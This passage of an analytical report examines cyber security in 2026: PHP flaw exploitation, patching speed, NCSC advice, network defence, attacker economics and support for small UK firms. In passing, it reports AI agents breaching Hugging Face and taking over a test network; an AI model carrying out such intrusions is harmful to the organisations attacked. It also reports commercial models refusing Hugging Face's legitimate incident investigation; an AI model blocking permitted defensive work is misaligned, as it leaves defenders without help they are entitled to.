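The attacks that followed were numerous but not very successful. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the end of the day. Not all such traffic is hostile, and about a third of the requests that Fastly stored from tools named after the flaw were labelled by their senders as defensive checks. The security company Sophos reported a successful break-in at a customer but withdrew the report after further analysis, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. In TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security says that a standard memory protection was probably stopping the attacks, and that most public exploits, many of them written by AI with little checking,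 did not work reliably on real systems.

### How long do attackers take, and who is counting?

Analysts measure time to exploit in several ways, and the PHP flaws give a different answer for each:

| What counts as the first exploitation | Date | Time to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt on an Amazon decoy | 17 October | Minus 4 days |
| Attempts by several attackers | 21 October, 02:00 UTC | Minus 12 hours |
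| CISA lists the flaws as exploited | 27 October | Plus 6 days |
| Confirmed break-in at a named organisation | None known by late October | – |

CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only when it has evidence of real attacks, so its dates are later than the first attacks. Dates from decoy systems err on the early side, because decoys record attempts that might have failed against a real system. Confirmed victims are the last evidence to appear. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, says in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that they usually come to light weeks or months later.

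Mandiant, Google's incident response company, put the average time from patch to exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and at five days for 2023. A few extreme cases can distort such an average, since a flaw that spies used for a year before the patch counts as minus 365 days and can cancel out dozens of ordinary ones. VulnCheck instead reports the share of exploited flaws it recorded that showed signs of attack on or before the day their CVE entry appeared, which was nearly a third in the first half of 2025. Both measures cover only flaws that attackers used, so neither shows how likely a new flaw is to be attacked quickly.

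### How long do defenders take?

Verizon's 2026 breach report, which pools data from many organisations, is the main source on this question. It covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). In 31% of these breaches, attackers got in by exploiting flaws, which overtook stolen passwords as a way in for the first time in the report's 19 years.

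Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix a known-exploited flaw, up from 32 the year before. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38%, according to the blog Hive Security (2026). If the rest stayed at least partly open, the 43-day median probably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing, and the typical flaw took longer. A full fix is also a strict test, since a company that updates 99 servers and misses one does not pass it.

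The fall from 38% to 26% came as the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*. Assuming both figures cover roughly the same flaws, an organisation that fixed 38 of 100 in the earlier year fixed 39 of 150 the next, so it did about as much work but left more flaws unfixed. Verizon's researchers likewise blame patching capacity more than AI-assisted attacks, as CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports. Their data ends in October 2025, six months before Mythos Preview, so it excludes the extra flaws AI has found since then.

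### The patch gap in numbers

Suppose half of the systems that still need a fix install it every *h* days. The share still exposed when attacks begin on day *t* is then

exposed share = 2^(−t/h)

| Half of the remaining systems patch every | Attacks begin on day 30 | Day 5 | Day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 89% | 98% |
| 7 days | 5% | 61% | 91% |
| 1 day | Almost none | 3% | 50% |

Defenders who patch at the slowest pace in the table used to have half of their systems safe when attacks began on day 30. If attacks begin on day 1, almost none are safe. To protect half again, they would have to patch thirty times faster, with a half-life of one day. If attacks begin before the patch exists, as with PHP, every system is exposed, however quickly its owner patches.

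The table makes moderate improvements look less useful than they are, because it counts only the systems exposed when attacks begin, and attackers need time to reach them all. If attacks begin on day 1, the average system stays open for about 42 more days with a half-life of 30 days, and about nine with a half-life of seven days.

For some software, the share of organisations exposed to a flaw can halve within a day of a fix. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* reports that, when WordPress published its July fix, 25% of organisations using WordPress had a vulnerable server facing the internet. A day later 10% did, which is a half-life of about 18 hours. The share with any vulnerable copy, including internal ones, fell only from 60% to 50% over the same day, a half-life of nearly four days. Wiz's data covers organisations that run systems in the cloud and pay attention to security,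 so patching was probably slower across the internet as a whole. The fix was also easy to apply, since a WordPress update is small and many sites install it automatically.

### The patch wave and the costs of haste

The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned organisations in 2026 to prepare for a surge of software updates as AI finds more flaws. By December his deputy, Peter Haigh, was asking them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. The formula supports Haigh, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability disclosure company Luta Security, says "patch faster is not a viable solution for most organizations". She told Infosecurity Magazine, in *What Fronter AI Models Like Mythos and GPT-Cyber Mean for Modern Cybersecurity*, that patching everything promptly was unachievable even before the new models.

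Patching quickly is risky because updates sometimes break things. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber security coordinator, describes the choice in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) as a 1% risk that a patch breaks something against an attack that could cost $50 million. If the breakage would cost $1 million and testing would catch it, skipping the test costs $10,000 on average. That is worth paying if the chance of such an attack during testing is above 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The chance was plainly higher than that for an internet-facing PHP server in October.

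The calculation changes when there are many updates. An organisation that installs 100 untested patches a month, each with a 1% risk of breaking something, has a 63% chance each month of at least one breakage. A hospital or a power station can't accept that, and most of those patches would have added little security. Daniel estimates that attackers ever exploit 5% or 6% of flaws, which would be between 2,400 and 2,900 of the 48,000 or so discovered in 2025.

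Nobody knows on the first day which few those are, so organisations can't simply patch them within hours and test the rest properly. CISA's catalogue, the usual guide, listed the PHP flaws six days after the patch. To patch within hours, organisations have to guess from what they know that day, such as whether the system faces the internet and whether an attacker needs a password. AI can help them sort the flaws if they have a list of their own systems.

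Some organisations switched off their systems. The UK took 32 government services offline over the PHP flaws, largely as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis shut its public database of economic statistics. Few successful attacks are known, so these shutdowns look excessive in hindsight, but the officials who ordered them could not have known that. Two days after the hurried patch, PHP's developers published advice on a related flaw that was harder to exploit and still present in the repaired versions.

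Many systems could not use the patch. The PHP Foundation issued fixes only for version 8.2 and later, but about 73% of PHP installations online were running versions it no longer supported. Volunteers filled part of the gap. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes how one of them, the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý, helped to supply updates for older versions. PHP also runs the control pages of network equipment and other devices. Their owners have to wait for the manufacturer, if it still exists, to supply an update, and an instruction to patch within hours does not help those whose devices will never get one.

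## What protects a system when patching is too slow?

On 17 October 2026, when someone first tried the PHP flaws on one of Amazon's decoys, no patch existed, so patching faster could not have protected any organisation. An organisation's safety depended on whether outsiders could reach its PHP servers, whether anything in front of those servers would stop an attack, and how far an intruder could get afterwards.

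Cases like this suggest that organisations should reduce their weaknesses and limit the damage when one is exploited, rather than try to match attackers' speed. According to techUK, NCSC's 2026 Annual Review similarly rejects the idea that people can find and patch every flaw as fast as machines discover them, and calls for technology that prevents whole classes of flaw and limits the impact of the rest.

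Others think defenders have to be fast. David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, writes in an SC Media commentary that defence has to run as fast as the attack. Richard Horne of the NCSC also seems to lean this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* reports that he told a RUSI audience in June that security is a continuous contest, not a risk to bring under control.

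Each view is right about a different part of an attack. A company can take a server off the internet months in advance, and the attacker's speed then makes no difference. But once an intruder is inside, the company has to act faster than the intruder does.

### NCSC's advice of December 2026

On 1 December, the day AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardened test network, NCSC's Peter Haigh published a list of measures. Infosecurity Magazine gives seven, and most of them work even when no patch exists:

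| Haigh's advice | Use before a patch exists |
|---|---|
| Take services off the internet if they don't need it, and put others behind a login system or a company VPN (an encrypted route into the network for staff) | Strangers can't reach the flaw |
| Know which systems are connected and who owns them | Someone can act at once |
| Deal with vulnerabilities within hours | Little, beyond shielding the system or switching it off |
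| Monitor continuously and respond quickly | Staff can catch an intruder who gets through |
| Be able to isolate and restore systems while critical services continue | Less damage |
| Take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them | Removes flaws that may never get a patch |
| Use passkeys, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse | Harder to spread, easier to recover |

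Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new and said only the urgency had changed. According to Help Net Security, he also told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Of his advice, this follows most directly from AISI's results. A company that decided in 2025 to tolerate an old server may have assumed that no skilled attacker would spend days on it, but GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run against a much better network cost $168.

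### What the 88% figure supports

There is good evidence that the list covers the right places. NCSC found that 88% of incidents in large organisations began in four familiar ways (public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and remote services). Its *7 things we learned* (2026) draws lessons from the 337 incidents that needed the agency's support in the year to August. techUK reports that even intruders linked to states often used flaws that the victims could already have patched.

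But attacks that use a familiar route aren't always preventable. The PHP attacks came through public-facing applications, the most familiar route, and at first nobody could patch against them. The 88% includes both victims of zero-days and organisations that ignored an update for a year. NCSC's cases also leave out organisations that stopped an attack early or never noticed it. The figure is therefore a good guide to where defences should go, but not to how many attacks they would prevent.

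### Closing the ways in

Reducing a system's exposure makes it harder for outsiders to find. The PaperCut operator had a list of 462 possible targets within an hour and a half, and a server that didn't respond to outside connections would probably not have been on it.

The earlier formula for the patch gap can be used to estimate how much this helps. Suppose a company has 200 servers with the same flaw, half of the remaining ones get the fix every seven days, and attacks begin a day after the patch is released. About 181 servers are still unpatched when attacks begin. If the company had already taken 150 of the 200 off the internet, outsiders could reach only about 45 unpatched servers. To get down to 45 by patching alone, it would have to fix half of the remaining servers every 11 hours. If attacks begin before the patch is released, outsiders can reach 50 vulnerable servers instead of 200.

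But an intruder may need only one of those 45, so the company gains most if it can hide every copy of a program. It can't hide a public website. It also can't hide a server it has forgotten, which is why Haigh wants an inventory with owners' names. The VPN itself is also reachable from the internet, and a flaw in it can expose everything behind it.

Strong authentication protects against stolen passwords. With a passkey, the user's phone or computer holds a secret key and uses it to answer a fresh challenge only from the website the key belongs to. The user types nothing that a fake site could collect, so password phishing fails however convincing an AI-written message is. Where a service doesn't support passkeys, Haigh recommends multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code. It is weaker because a deceived user can pass on the code.

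Passkeys don't help if the intruder already controls the user's device or persuades a help desk to reset the account. They also do little to protect logins between programs, which use stored keys that may stay valid for years. Tom Lovell of the IT company Infinity Group tells ITPro that organisations should keep reviewing these machine identities along with administrators' accounts.

Filtering at the edge means putting a firewall or a filtering service between the internet and the server that inspects each request and drops those that resemble a known attack. A filtering company can send a new rule to all its customers as soon as it understands a flaw, and they don't have to change their own software. This can protect them while they test the patch.

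There is little evidence on how well filtering stops AI-driven attacks, apart from single cases such as the Cloudflare firewall that blocked a PaperCut attempt. Filtering should work less well against an attacker that keeps trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past a filter, an agent that makes 20 different attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The filter therefore has to block the sender after a few failures, but the attacker can come back from another address.

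Some systems are too old for most of these measures. The energy sector, for example, still uses equipment that nobody meant to connect to the internet. Haigh advises owners to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an intruder may already be inside. The assumption is sensible, because Horne says hostile states are now establishing footholds in infrastructure for use in a future conflict. Disconnecting the old system won't remove an intruder who has moved to another machine, so the owner has to search other machines too.

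Many organisations can't afford to replace equipment that they can't patch safely. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell suggests separating it from other systems, restricting access with firewalls and watching for unusual activity.

### Limiting the damage

Horne argued in June that breaches are inevitable but catastrophic impacts are not, according to Professional Security's *RUSI Annual Security Lecture 2026, comment*. He gave payment cards as an example of security that has worked. Card fraud has never stopped, but banks can cancel a stolen card at once and cap what a thief can spend with it.

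Dividing a network limits losses in a similar way. On an undivided network of 1,000 machines, an intruder on one machine can try to reach all the others. Suppose the company splits the network into 20 zones of 50 machines, and the intruder has a 20% chance of getting from the first zone into each of the others. The intruder then reaches 240 machines on average. If the same administrator's password works in every zone, that chance may be close to 100%, and dividing the network barely reduces the losses.

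AISI's Zero Energy network had three separately administered areas, but a misconfigured router helped both Astra models take over the research area. Specialists built the network, so ordinary companies have probably made similar mistakes.

Companies can test how well the divisions within their networks stop an attacker from spreading. In an "assumed breach" exercise, testers start with access to part of the network and try to reach the rest. IT Pro's *NCSC issues advice on cyber adversary simulation* reports that the NCSC thinks this can be more useful to organisations with mature security than a test that starts outside the network. It also reports that the NCSC planned to launch a scheme in November 2026 to approve testing companies.

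Recovery determines how long the damage lasts. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* describes advice from July 2026 to restore "minimum viable operations" first, meaning the least an organisation needs to keep going, with temporary workarounds if necessary. The Department for Work and Pensions similarly kept paying pensions and benefits in November while many of its online services were down. A full rebuild comes later and should remove whatever let the attacker in.

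NCSC wants organisations to practise all this by switching to standby systems, shutting down and restarting, and rebuilding from backups. Backups can fail without anyone noticing. If an organisation needs ten systems and each backup has a 95% chance of restoring properly, all ten will work only about 60% of the time. Intruders also look for backups, so organisations have to keep them out of reach. Even a working backup cannot undo the theft of patient records. Thornton adds that managers should agree in advance who can authorise containment measures that might interrupt services.

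### Removing whole classes of flaw

The measures described so far leave flaws in place. Prevention by design tries to stop programmers from introducing certain kinds of flaw at all. The best-known kind is the memory error, in which a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. C and C++ leave much of the work of managing memory to the programmer. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Java, automatically check for most of these mistakes before or while the program runs. Using them would prevent many of the flaws that AI finds most easily.

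Google has some of the strongest evidence that memory-safe languages reduce memory errors. From about 2019 it wrote more of Android's new code in these languages and left most of the old code alone. It reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24%. Google's explanation was that most flaws are in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. A company could therefore get much of the benefit without rewriting everything.

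This evidence comes from one company's product and predates the latest models. Horne says frontier AI is already good at finding long-standing flaws. If old code looked safe partly because people had stopped finding flaws in it, leaving it alone is riskier than it was in 2024.

Replacing old code is slow. A company that rewrites a tenth of its remaining old code each year still has 59% of it after five years and 35% after ten. Rewriting can also introduce new mistakes, and every customer then has to install the new version. A hospital scanner or factory controller may run its original software for decades.

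Memory-safe languages also don't prevent logic errors. The document program in the clinic example sent files without checking who had asked for them, and it would have done the same if it had been written in Rust. A different design could have helped, such as a framework that refuses every request the programmer hasn't explicitly allowed. No known design prevents every kind of flaw, and design doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password.

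NCSC also expects technology companies to use AI throughout development, to find flaws before release and to write and test fixes. It is encouraging them to have products examined at its Cyber Resilience Test Facilities, so that buyers have some evidence of which ones are secure. Without it, buyers can't easily reward a supplier that spent years removing a class of flaw.

### Noticing an intruder

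Organisations detect intruders by recording logins, running programs and network connections, and raising an alert when something looks unusual. Most alerts are harmless. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day and ten of them are real. If an AI model picks out 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the staff have about 109 alerts to read, nine of which are real. They can read 109 in a day but not 10,000, though they miss the one real alert the model didn't flag.

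Fast automated attacks may be easier to notice than careful human ones, because every failed attempt can leave a record. Mytton notes that most of the roughly 17,000 actions in the July attack on Hugging Face achieved nothing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the signs of an AI-driven attack include many simultaneous actions, repeated actions and routes a human would not take. It also warns that traditional detection tools have difficulty detecting such attacks, so an attack that leaves many records can still go unnoticed if nobody can process them.

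One attack can't show that automated attacks are noisy in general. An attacker could run only a few agents at a time and have them work slowly, though this would lose much of the advantage of using agents and give defenders more time. AISI's ranges don't settle the question either, because they gave the models little reason to avoid detection.

AISI and NCSC have jointly identified three defensive uses of AI: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Hardening has the most evidence, from Project Glasswing and NCSC's search for flaws in government code. Evidence for the other two comes mostly from individual incidents. A better test would put a defending model and an attacking model on the same cyber range, and count how often the defender caught the attacker in time and how often it shut down something harmless.

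Those false alarms matter because a fast response has to be partly automatic. When the PaperCut agents gained full control of a network, they took between five and 144 minutes, and a person woken at night may need longer to understand an alert. Locking one account by mistake is a nuisance, but disconnecting a hospital ward could hurt someone. It makes sense to start by automating responses that are easy to reverse and do little harm if mistaken, and to keep a person in charge of the rest.

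### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, used AI to defend itself against the July attack by OpenAI's agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separates real warnings from everyday noise in the company's security records, and a combination of these warnings revealed the intrusion. By then the agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials.

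The company then needed to know what the intruder had done. Its staff ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. By Hugging Face's own estimate, this took hours instead of the usual days. The list of credentials was useful because a company that doesn't know which ones an intruder has touched must either replace them all or risk leaving a way back in.

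Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. They refused because the analysis involved sending them large amounts of real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the safeguards also blocked work on malware. The staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials within the company.

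Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. It also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. That is reasonable, but a company under attack has no time to deal with a filter that blocks its requests, and the attacker may be using a model without one.

To remove the intruder, staff closed the original way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. They also began replacing other credentials as a precaution. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

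The response limited the damage but was only partly successful in acting quickly. The intruder had spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Afterwards Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests this had not always happened before. AI saved the most time in the investigation, after the intruder had got in.

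### Cyber Shield

Few organisations have Hugging Face's engineers or computers. NCSC's answer is Cyber Shield, which it announced in July 2026 as a national system of automated defence. techUK describes it as a five-year programme in which NCSC provides the core platform and data, while industry builds the defensive tools. Security companies and open-source developers would also run the agents. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport will work with industry on the standards the agents will use to exchange information.

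The main attraction is sharing, because an attack on one organisation could help protect the others within minutes. The NCSC already offers a simpler version, its Early Warning service, which told 8,500 organisations about suspected compromises in the year to August 2026. Enrolment rose by 52%. But a warning helps only if someone acts on it, and a small firm may have nobody to do so.

Cyber Shield's agents could act without waiting for the firm. That would require someone to decide when one company's agent may disconnect another company's system, and who is responsible if the alarm was false. In November 2026 the department had not yet consulted on the standards, so there were no results by which to judge the programme.

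## Which defenders fall behind, and who bears the cost?

Little of NCSC's December advice was new, and many organisations had ignored it for years. In 2025 only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, who quote these government figures in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call organisations like these "trailing-edge". They invest little in security and cannot quickly change their defences.

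Theories of the offence-defence balance usually assume a different kind of defender. When Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens if both sides put in more effort, they assumed the defender bears the risk of weak security, and so has a reason to spend more, and can turn the money into better defences in time. Murphy and Stone think this fits companies such as Google, which look for unknown flaws in other people's software as well as their own. If an organisation meets neither condition, it hardly matters whether AI gives defenders better tools than attackers, because the organisation won't use them.

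Organisations that fall behind aren't always small. Equifax, an American credit reference agency, had a security chief, an IT department and regular audits. Years before its 2017 breach, an audit found eight faults in how it installed patches and recommended an accurate inventory of its systems, but the company did not act in time. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, an open-source component, announced a critical flaw. Equifax's staff patched the copies they knew about within days but missed one in an old web application. Attackers got in through that copy on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax did not notice the breach until 30 July.

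### Cheaper attacks and less time

Like Zhuo and colleagues, Murphy and Stone think a shortage of skilled attackers kept such organisations fairly safe until recently. They add that fear of arrest also deterred attacks, and argue that AI weakens both limits. Beginners can attempt attacks that used to take years of study, and investigators may lose clues to a culprit's identity, such as working hours and reused tools.

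The point about clues is the least certain. The PaperCut agents kept such good notes that investigators could reconstruct much of the campaign, but the investigators learned little about the operator beyond a probable native language.

AI also leaves defenders less time. Attackers can use it to turn a patch into an exploit within hours, and a patch also suggests where similar flaws may lie. In the summer of 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and days later Chinese state hackers were using a related flaw that it had not fixed. The hackers didn't need AI to do this, but Murphy and Stone expect AI to make it easier. They conclude that it won't be enough for organisations that lag behind to catch up with the best defenders of 2025, because those defenders will soon be too slow as well.

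### When a small target pays

A criminal who wants money will attack if the expected takings exceed the cost of the attempt. If p is the chance of success, V the takings, h the cost of collecting them and c the cost of the attempt, then

profit per attempt = p × (V − h) − c

Here are two invented targets. A skilled person's attempt costs £300 and an AI agent's costs £10, with the same chance of success.

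| | Dental practice | Large manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 2% | 0.5% |
| Takings from a success | £5,000 | £500,000 |
| Cost of collecting them | £1,000 | £20,000 |
| Profit per attempt at £300 | −£220 | £2,100 |
| Profit per attempt at £10 | £70 | £2,390 |

Cheaper attempts make the manufacturer about 14% more profitable to attack, which changes little because criminals were already attacking manufacturers. The dental practice, however, becomes profitable to attack without having changed anything. When each attempt cost £300, the practice was an unattractive target as long as fewer than 7.5% of attempts succeeded. At £10, that threshold falls to 0.25%, so deterring attackers requires a success rate thirty times lower.

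It can still get below the threshold. If basic measures cut the attacker's chance of success to 0.2%, the attacker loses an average of £2 per attempt. But that protection lasts only until an attempt costs the attacker less than £8.

The example assumes that a criminal can always find someone to collect the money for £1,000. But 10,000 attempts on practices like this one would produce 200 victims, and somebody has to negotiate with each of them and move the money without getting caught. A gang that can handle only 20 victims will pick the 20 richest. This may be why the PaperCut operator did not follow up every break-in. So small targets may have some protection because there are so many of them, until AI can collect the money too.

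### Why firms spend too little

A firm deciding what to spend on security counts its own losses. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) puts the average cost of a significant attack on a UK organisation at £195,000. Suppose an upgrade costs £10,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of such an attack from 5% to 1%. It saves the firm £7,800 a year on average, so a sensible owner turns it down. If the attack also costs other people £195,000, the upgrade saves £15,600 a year in total and is worth buying, but half of that saving goes to customers and suppliers, who don't make the decision.

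Economists call the losses a company's breach causes to people outside it externalities. After its breach, Equifax agreed to pay at least $380 million in compensation, about $2.57 for each person whose records the attackers took. Leaked details can lead to identity theft, and leaked passwords let attackers into other accounts where people have reused them. Customers who are harmed rarely know which company's failure was to blame.

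Attackers' gains are also a poor measure of the damage they cause. WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself from computer to computer in 2017, caused more than $4 billion in losses, while its victims paid about $250,000 in ransom. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but each organisation that had not installed it gave WannaCry another place to spread from. Britain's National Health Service was among the victims.

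Other people don't always suffer more than the owner, though. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for several weeks and badly hurt the company's sales and results, according to LBC's *‘Vulnerable’ SMEs to get discount on Government-backed cyber security scheme*. Firms that can't operate lose money immediately. The argument that others suffer more is strongest for stolen data, where the company can keep trading while its customers deal with the consequences.

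### Small firms

In the UK government's latest survey, which covered 2,112 businesses, 46% of small firms and 42% of micro firms (fewer than ten staff) identified a breach or attack over twelve months, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Essentials in 2026* (2026). Across all businesses it was 43%, or about 612,000. Being very small therefore did little to protect a firm from being targeted, mainly because most of these attacks were phishing messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Micro firms probably miss more attacks than larger firms do, so the real difference may be even smaller.

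Serious attacks are much rarer. The UK government estimates that cyber threats cost businesses £14.71 billion a year. If each significant attack costs £195,000, that would be about 75,000 a year, or one for every 19 businesses. An owner could go ten years without one and conclude that criminals aren't interested. Many smaller organisations also lack the resources to invest in security, as the minister Kanishka Narayan accepted in a written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2025).

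### Schools and councils

The best evidence on schools comes from the PaperCut campaign, in which the attacker picked a product that schools commonly use and hit many victims in education. The campaign shows that an attacker who chooses a product instead of a victim can hit schools in large numbers, but not that schools are weaker than other organisations.

The case that local councils fall behind is an inference from their circumstances. They run many services on fixed yearly budgets, and they lack the commercial pressure that firms face because residents can't switch councils if theirs loses their data. A district council also has no reserve of staff like the one the Department for Work and Pensions moved to its telephones in November 2026. Schools and councils would have to share the government's £24 million for public sector defences with every other qualifying public body.

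### Machines that nobody can patch

Operators of power stations, water plants and factories can fall behind even when they have plenty of money. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, and finds that researchers tend to assume things like offline testing and transparent models, whereas operators have to keep old equipment running continuously, with little time for tests and with safety at stake. If a plant can install fixes only during a yearly maintenance stop, a fix released on a random day waits six months on average.

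The fix may also never arrive. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers steal sensitive information from servers. Websites could install the fix quickly, but owners of industrial control systems that contained the same code had to wait weeks for manufacturers to rebuild and test their products. Some manufacturers had gone out of business and could not provide a fix.

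Sam Thornton of Bridewell told ITPro that manufacturers and retailers are also at risk because they rely on connected physical equipment, and that older systems may be unable to support modern security controls. In autumn 2026 attackers hit internet-connected supermarket fridges, and techUK reports that NCSC's leaders answered several questions about fridges at the launch of their Annual Review.

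### Why banks are different

Banks come closer to meeting both of Murphy and Stone's conditions. They have a reason to spend on defence because they can lose money directly and regulators hold them responsible for keeping their services running. Many also have the means. JPMorganChase, for instance, had early access to Mythos Preview.

In a joint 2026 statement, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told financial firms that their boards should understand the risks of frontier AI well enough to set strategy. They said firms should account for systems that suppliers no longer support when making investment decisions, and consider whether they have appropriate insurance. They also want firms to find and fix flaws faster and more often, using automation where appropriate, while controlling the risk that the fixes cause problems.

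The regulators said that none of these expectations was new. Unlike the NCSC's advice to everyone else, the expectations rest on existing operational resilience rules that the regulators can enforce. A school that leaves an unsupported server running for another year may hear nothing about it unless someone breaks in.

Florian Pouchet of the consultancy Wavestone told ITPro that the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors. This is his impression, and regulated firms tend to be richer, so it doesn't prove that regulation made them safer. Not all financial firms are well defended, either. The FCA and its partners warned that those which had underinvested in the basics were likely to become "progressively more exposed".

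Rules for banks also affect some of their suppliers, because the authorities expect firms to manage risks from third parties. A bank can, for example, put security terms in its contract with a small software company. The authorities mention open-source components as part of the same problem, but a bank can't set such terms with the volunteers who maintain them.

### Does defence spread too?

Trailing-edge organisations can rely on defences that others build, and many already do. Many WordPress sites installed the July 2026 fix automatically, and a cloud provider can patch its service for every customer at once. A five-person firm that keeps its email, accounts and files with large cloud companies has almost nothing of its own to patch. It may well be safer than a hospital that spends a hundred times as much on security but must maintain a thousand old machines.

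This weakens the idea of a divide between rich and poor organisations, which is roughly how the NCSC's 2025 forecast of a "digital divide" reads. The divide may instead be partly between organisations whose software someone else maintains and those that maintain old systems themselves.

However, cloud services leave the login as the weak point. Even if a supplier removes every flaw from its email service, a criminal with an employee's password can still read the email. According to IBTimes UK, 88% of the businesses that identified a breach or attack reported phishing, and only 47% of all businesses used two-factor authentication for their networks or applications.

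Cheap AI tools are a less convincing answer so far. Murphy and Stone think automated code review is an easy gain, but only for organisations that write their own software. AI that keeps an inventory of systems could have found Equifax's forgotten application. However, every network is different, so each organisation has to adapt such a tool and pay to run it. Better agents may have made adapting it easier since Murphy and Stone wrote in 2025, but someone still has to give an agent access to everything and act on its findings.

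According to techUK, NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI defence, but also sees a chance for AI to bring advanced protection to organisations that could not afford it before. Both could happen, since a dental practice could become safer even as its security fell further behind a bank's. The practice only needs to be secure enough that attacking it loses money. Whether it becomes safer depends on whether cheap defence lowers the attacker's chance of success faster than AI lowers the cost of an attempt.

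### Remedies and current support

Murphy and Stone advise organisations to put one senior person in charge of security, with the power to approve changes and occasionally overrule other priorities. They also recommend checking a supplier's security record before buying, measuring how long patches take to reach every machine, using AI to review in-house code, and cataloguing systems. Many firms wait until after an attack to act, which works badly if they are all attacked at about the same time, because there are too few specialists to help everyone and repairs can take years.

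One proposal is for governments to let people sue companies that lose their data through negligent security, with a legal minimum standard for that security, and to subsidise audits for small firms. Its proponents accept that lawsuits would influence large companies more than small ones. A right to sue over lost data would also not cover an attack that stops a service without stealing anything.

Liability could fall on software makers instead. One supplier can often remove a flaw more cheaply than thousands of customers can protect themselves from it, but making suppliers liable would not fix products whose makers have gone out of business. techUK reports that the UK government plans to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit".

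For now, most UK help for small firms comes through Cyber Essentials, a certificate for organisations that have five basic controls. The London Weekly's *New government cyber security campaign urges UK businesses to lock the door* lists them as firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, user access control and malware protection. Since 3 November 2026, small and medium-sized firms have been able to get a new certificate at a 75% discount, for £80 to £125 plus VAT.

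techUK's *Government launches package to support SMEs with cyber resilience* (2026) divides the £9.4 million package into two parts:

- £2.4 million for the discount, until the end of March 2027 or until the money runs out
- £7 million for free certificates and expert advice for selected suppliers of companies that have signed the government's Cyber Resilience Pledge, until March 2029

LBC reports that the discount should reach about 6,000 businesses. If 612,000 is 43% of UK businesses, there are about 1.4 million, so the discount would reach roughly one in 240. It is open only to firms that have not held a certificate in the past four years, and the government is giving it out first come, first served, which favours owners who follow cyber security news over those who have never thought about the subject. The supplier scheme looks better targeted, because a large customer can seek out a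 small firm that would not have applied by itself.

The government cites 92% fewer insurance claims among organisations with Cyber Essentials as proof that the scheme works. The certificate probably accounts for only part of the difference, because careful firms are more likely to get certified and would have made fewer claims anyway. The scheme's five controls are still sensible and address several of the usual ways attackers get in.

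### How to tell whether the gap is narrowing

The share of businesses using two-factor authentication rose from 40% to 47% between the two surveys, and techUK reports that Cyber Essentials certifications grew by almost 20% in a year, though from a low base. SC Media UK's *UK pledges £90M for SME cyber resilience* says that the scheme had recently passed 10,000 certificates a quarter for the first time, which is about 40,000 a year, or at most 3% of businesses. At 20% growth a year, the scheme would take about seven years to reach 10% of businesses.

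Average patching time can fall while the gap between fast and slow organisations grows. If the faster half cut their patching time from 40 days to 5 while the slower half went from 60 days to 80, the average would fall from 50 days to 42.5, but the gap between the two halves would grow from 20 days to 75. Showing whether the slowest were catching up would require publishing separate patching times for small firms, public bodies and industrial operators.

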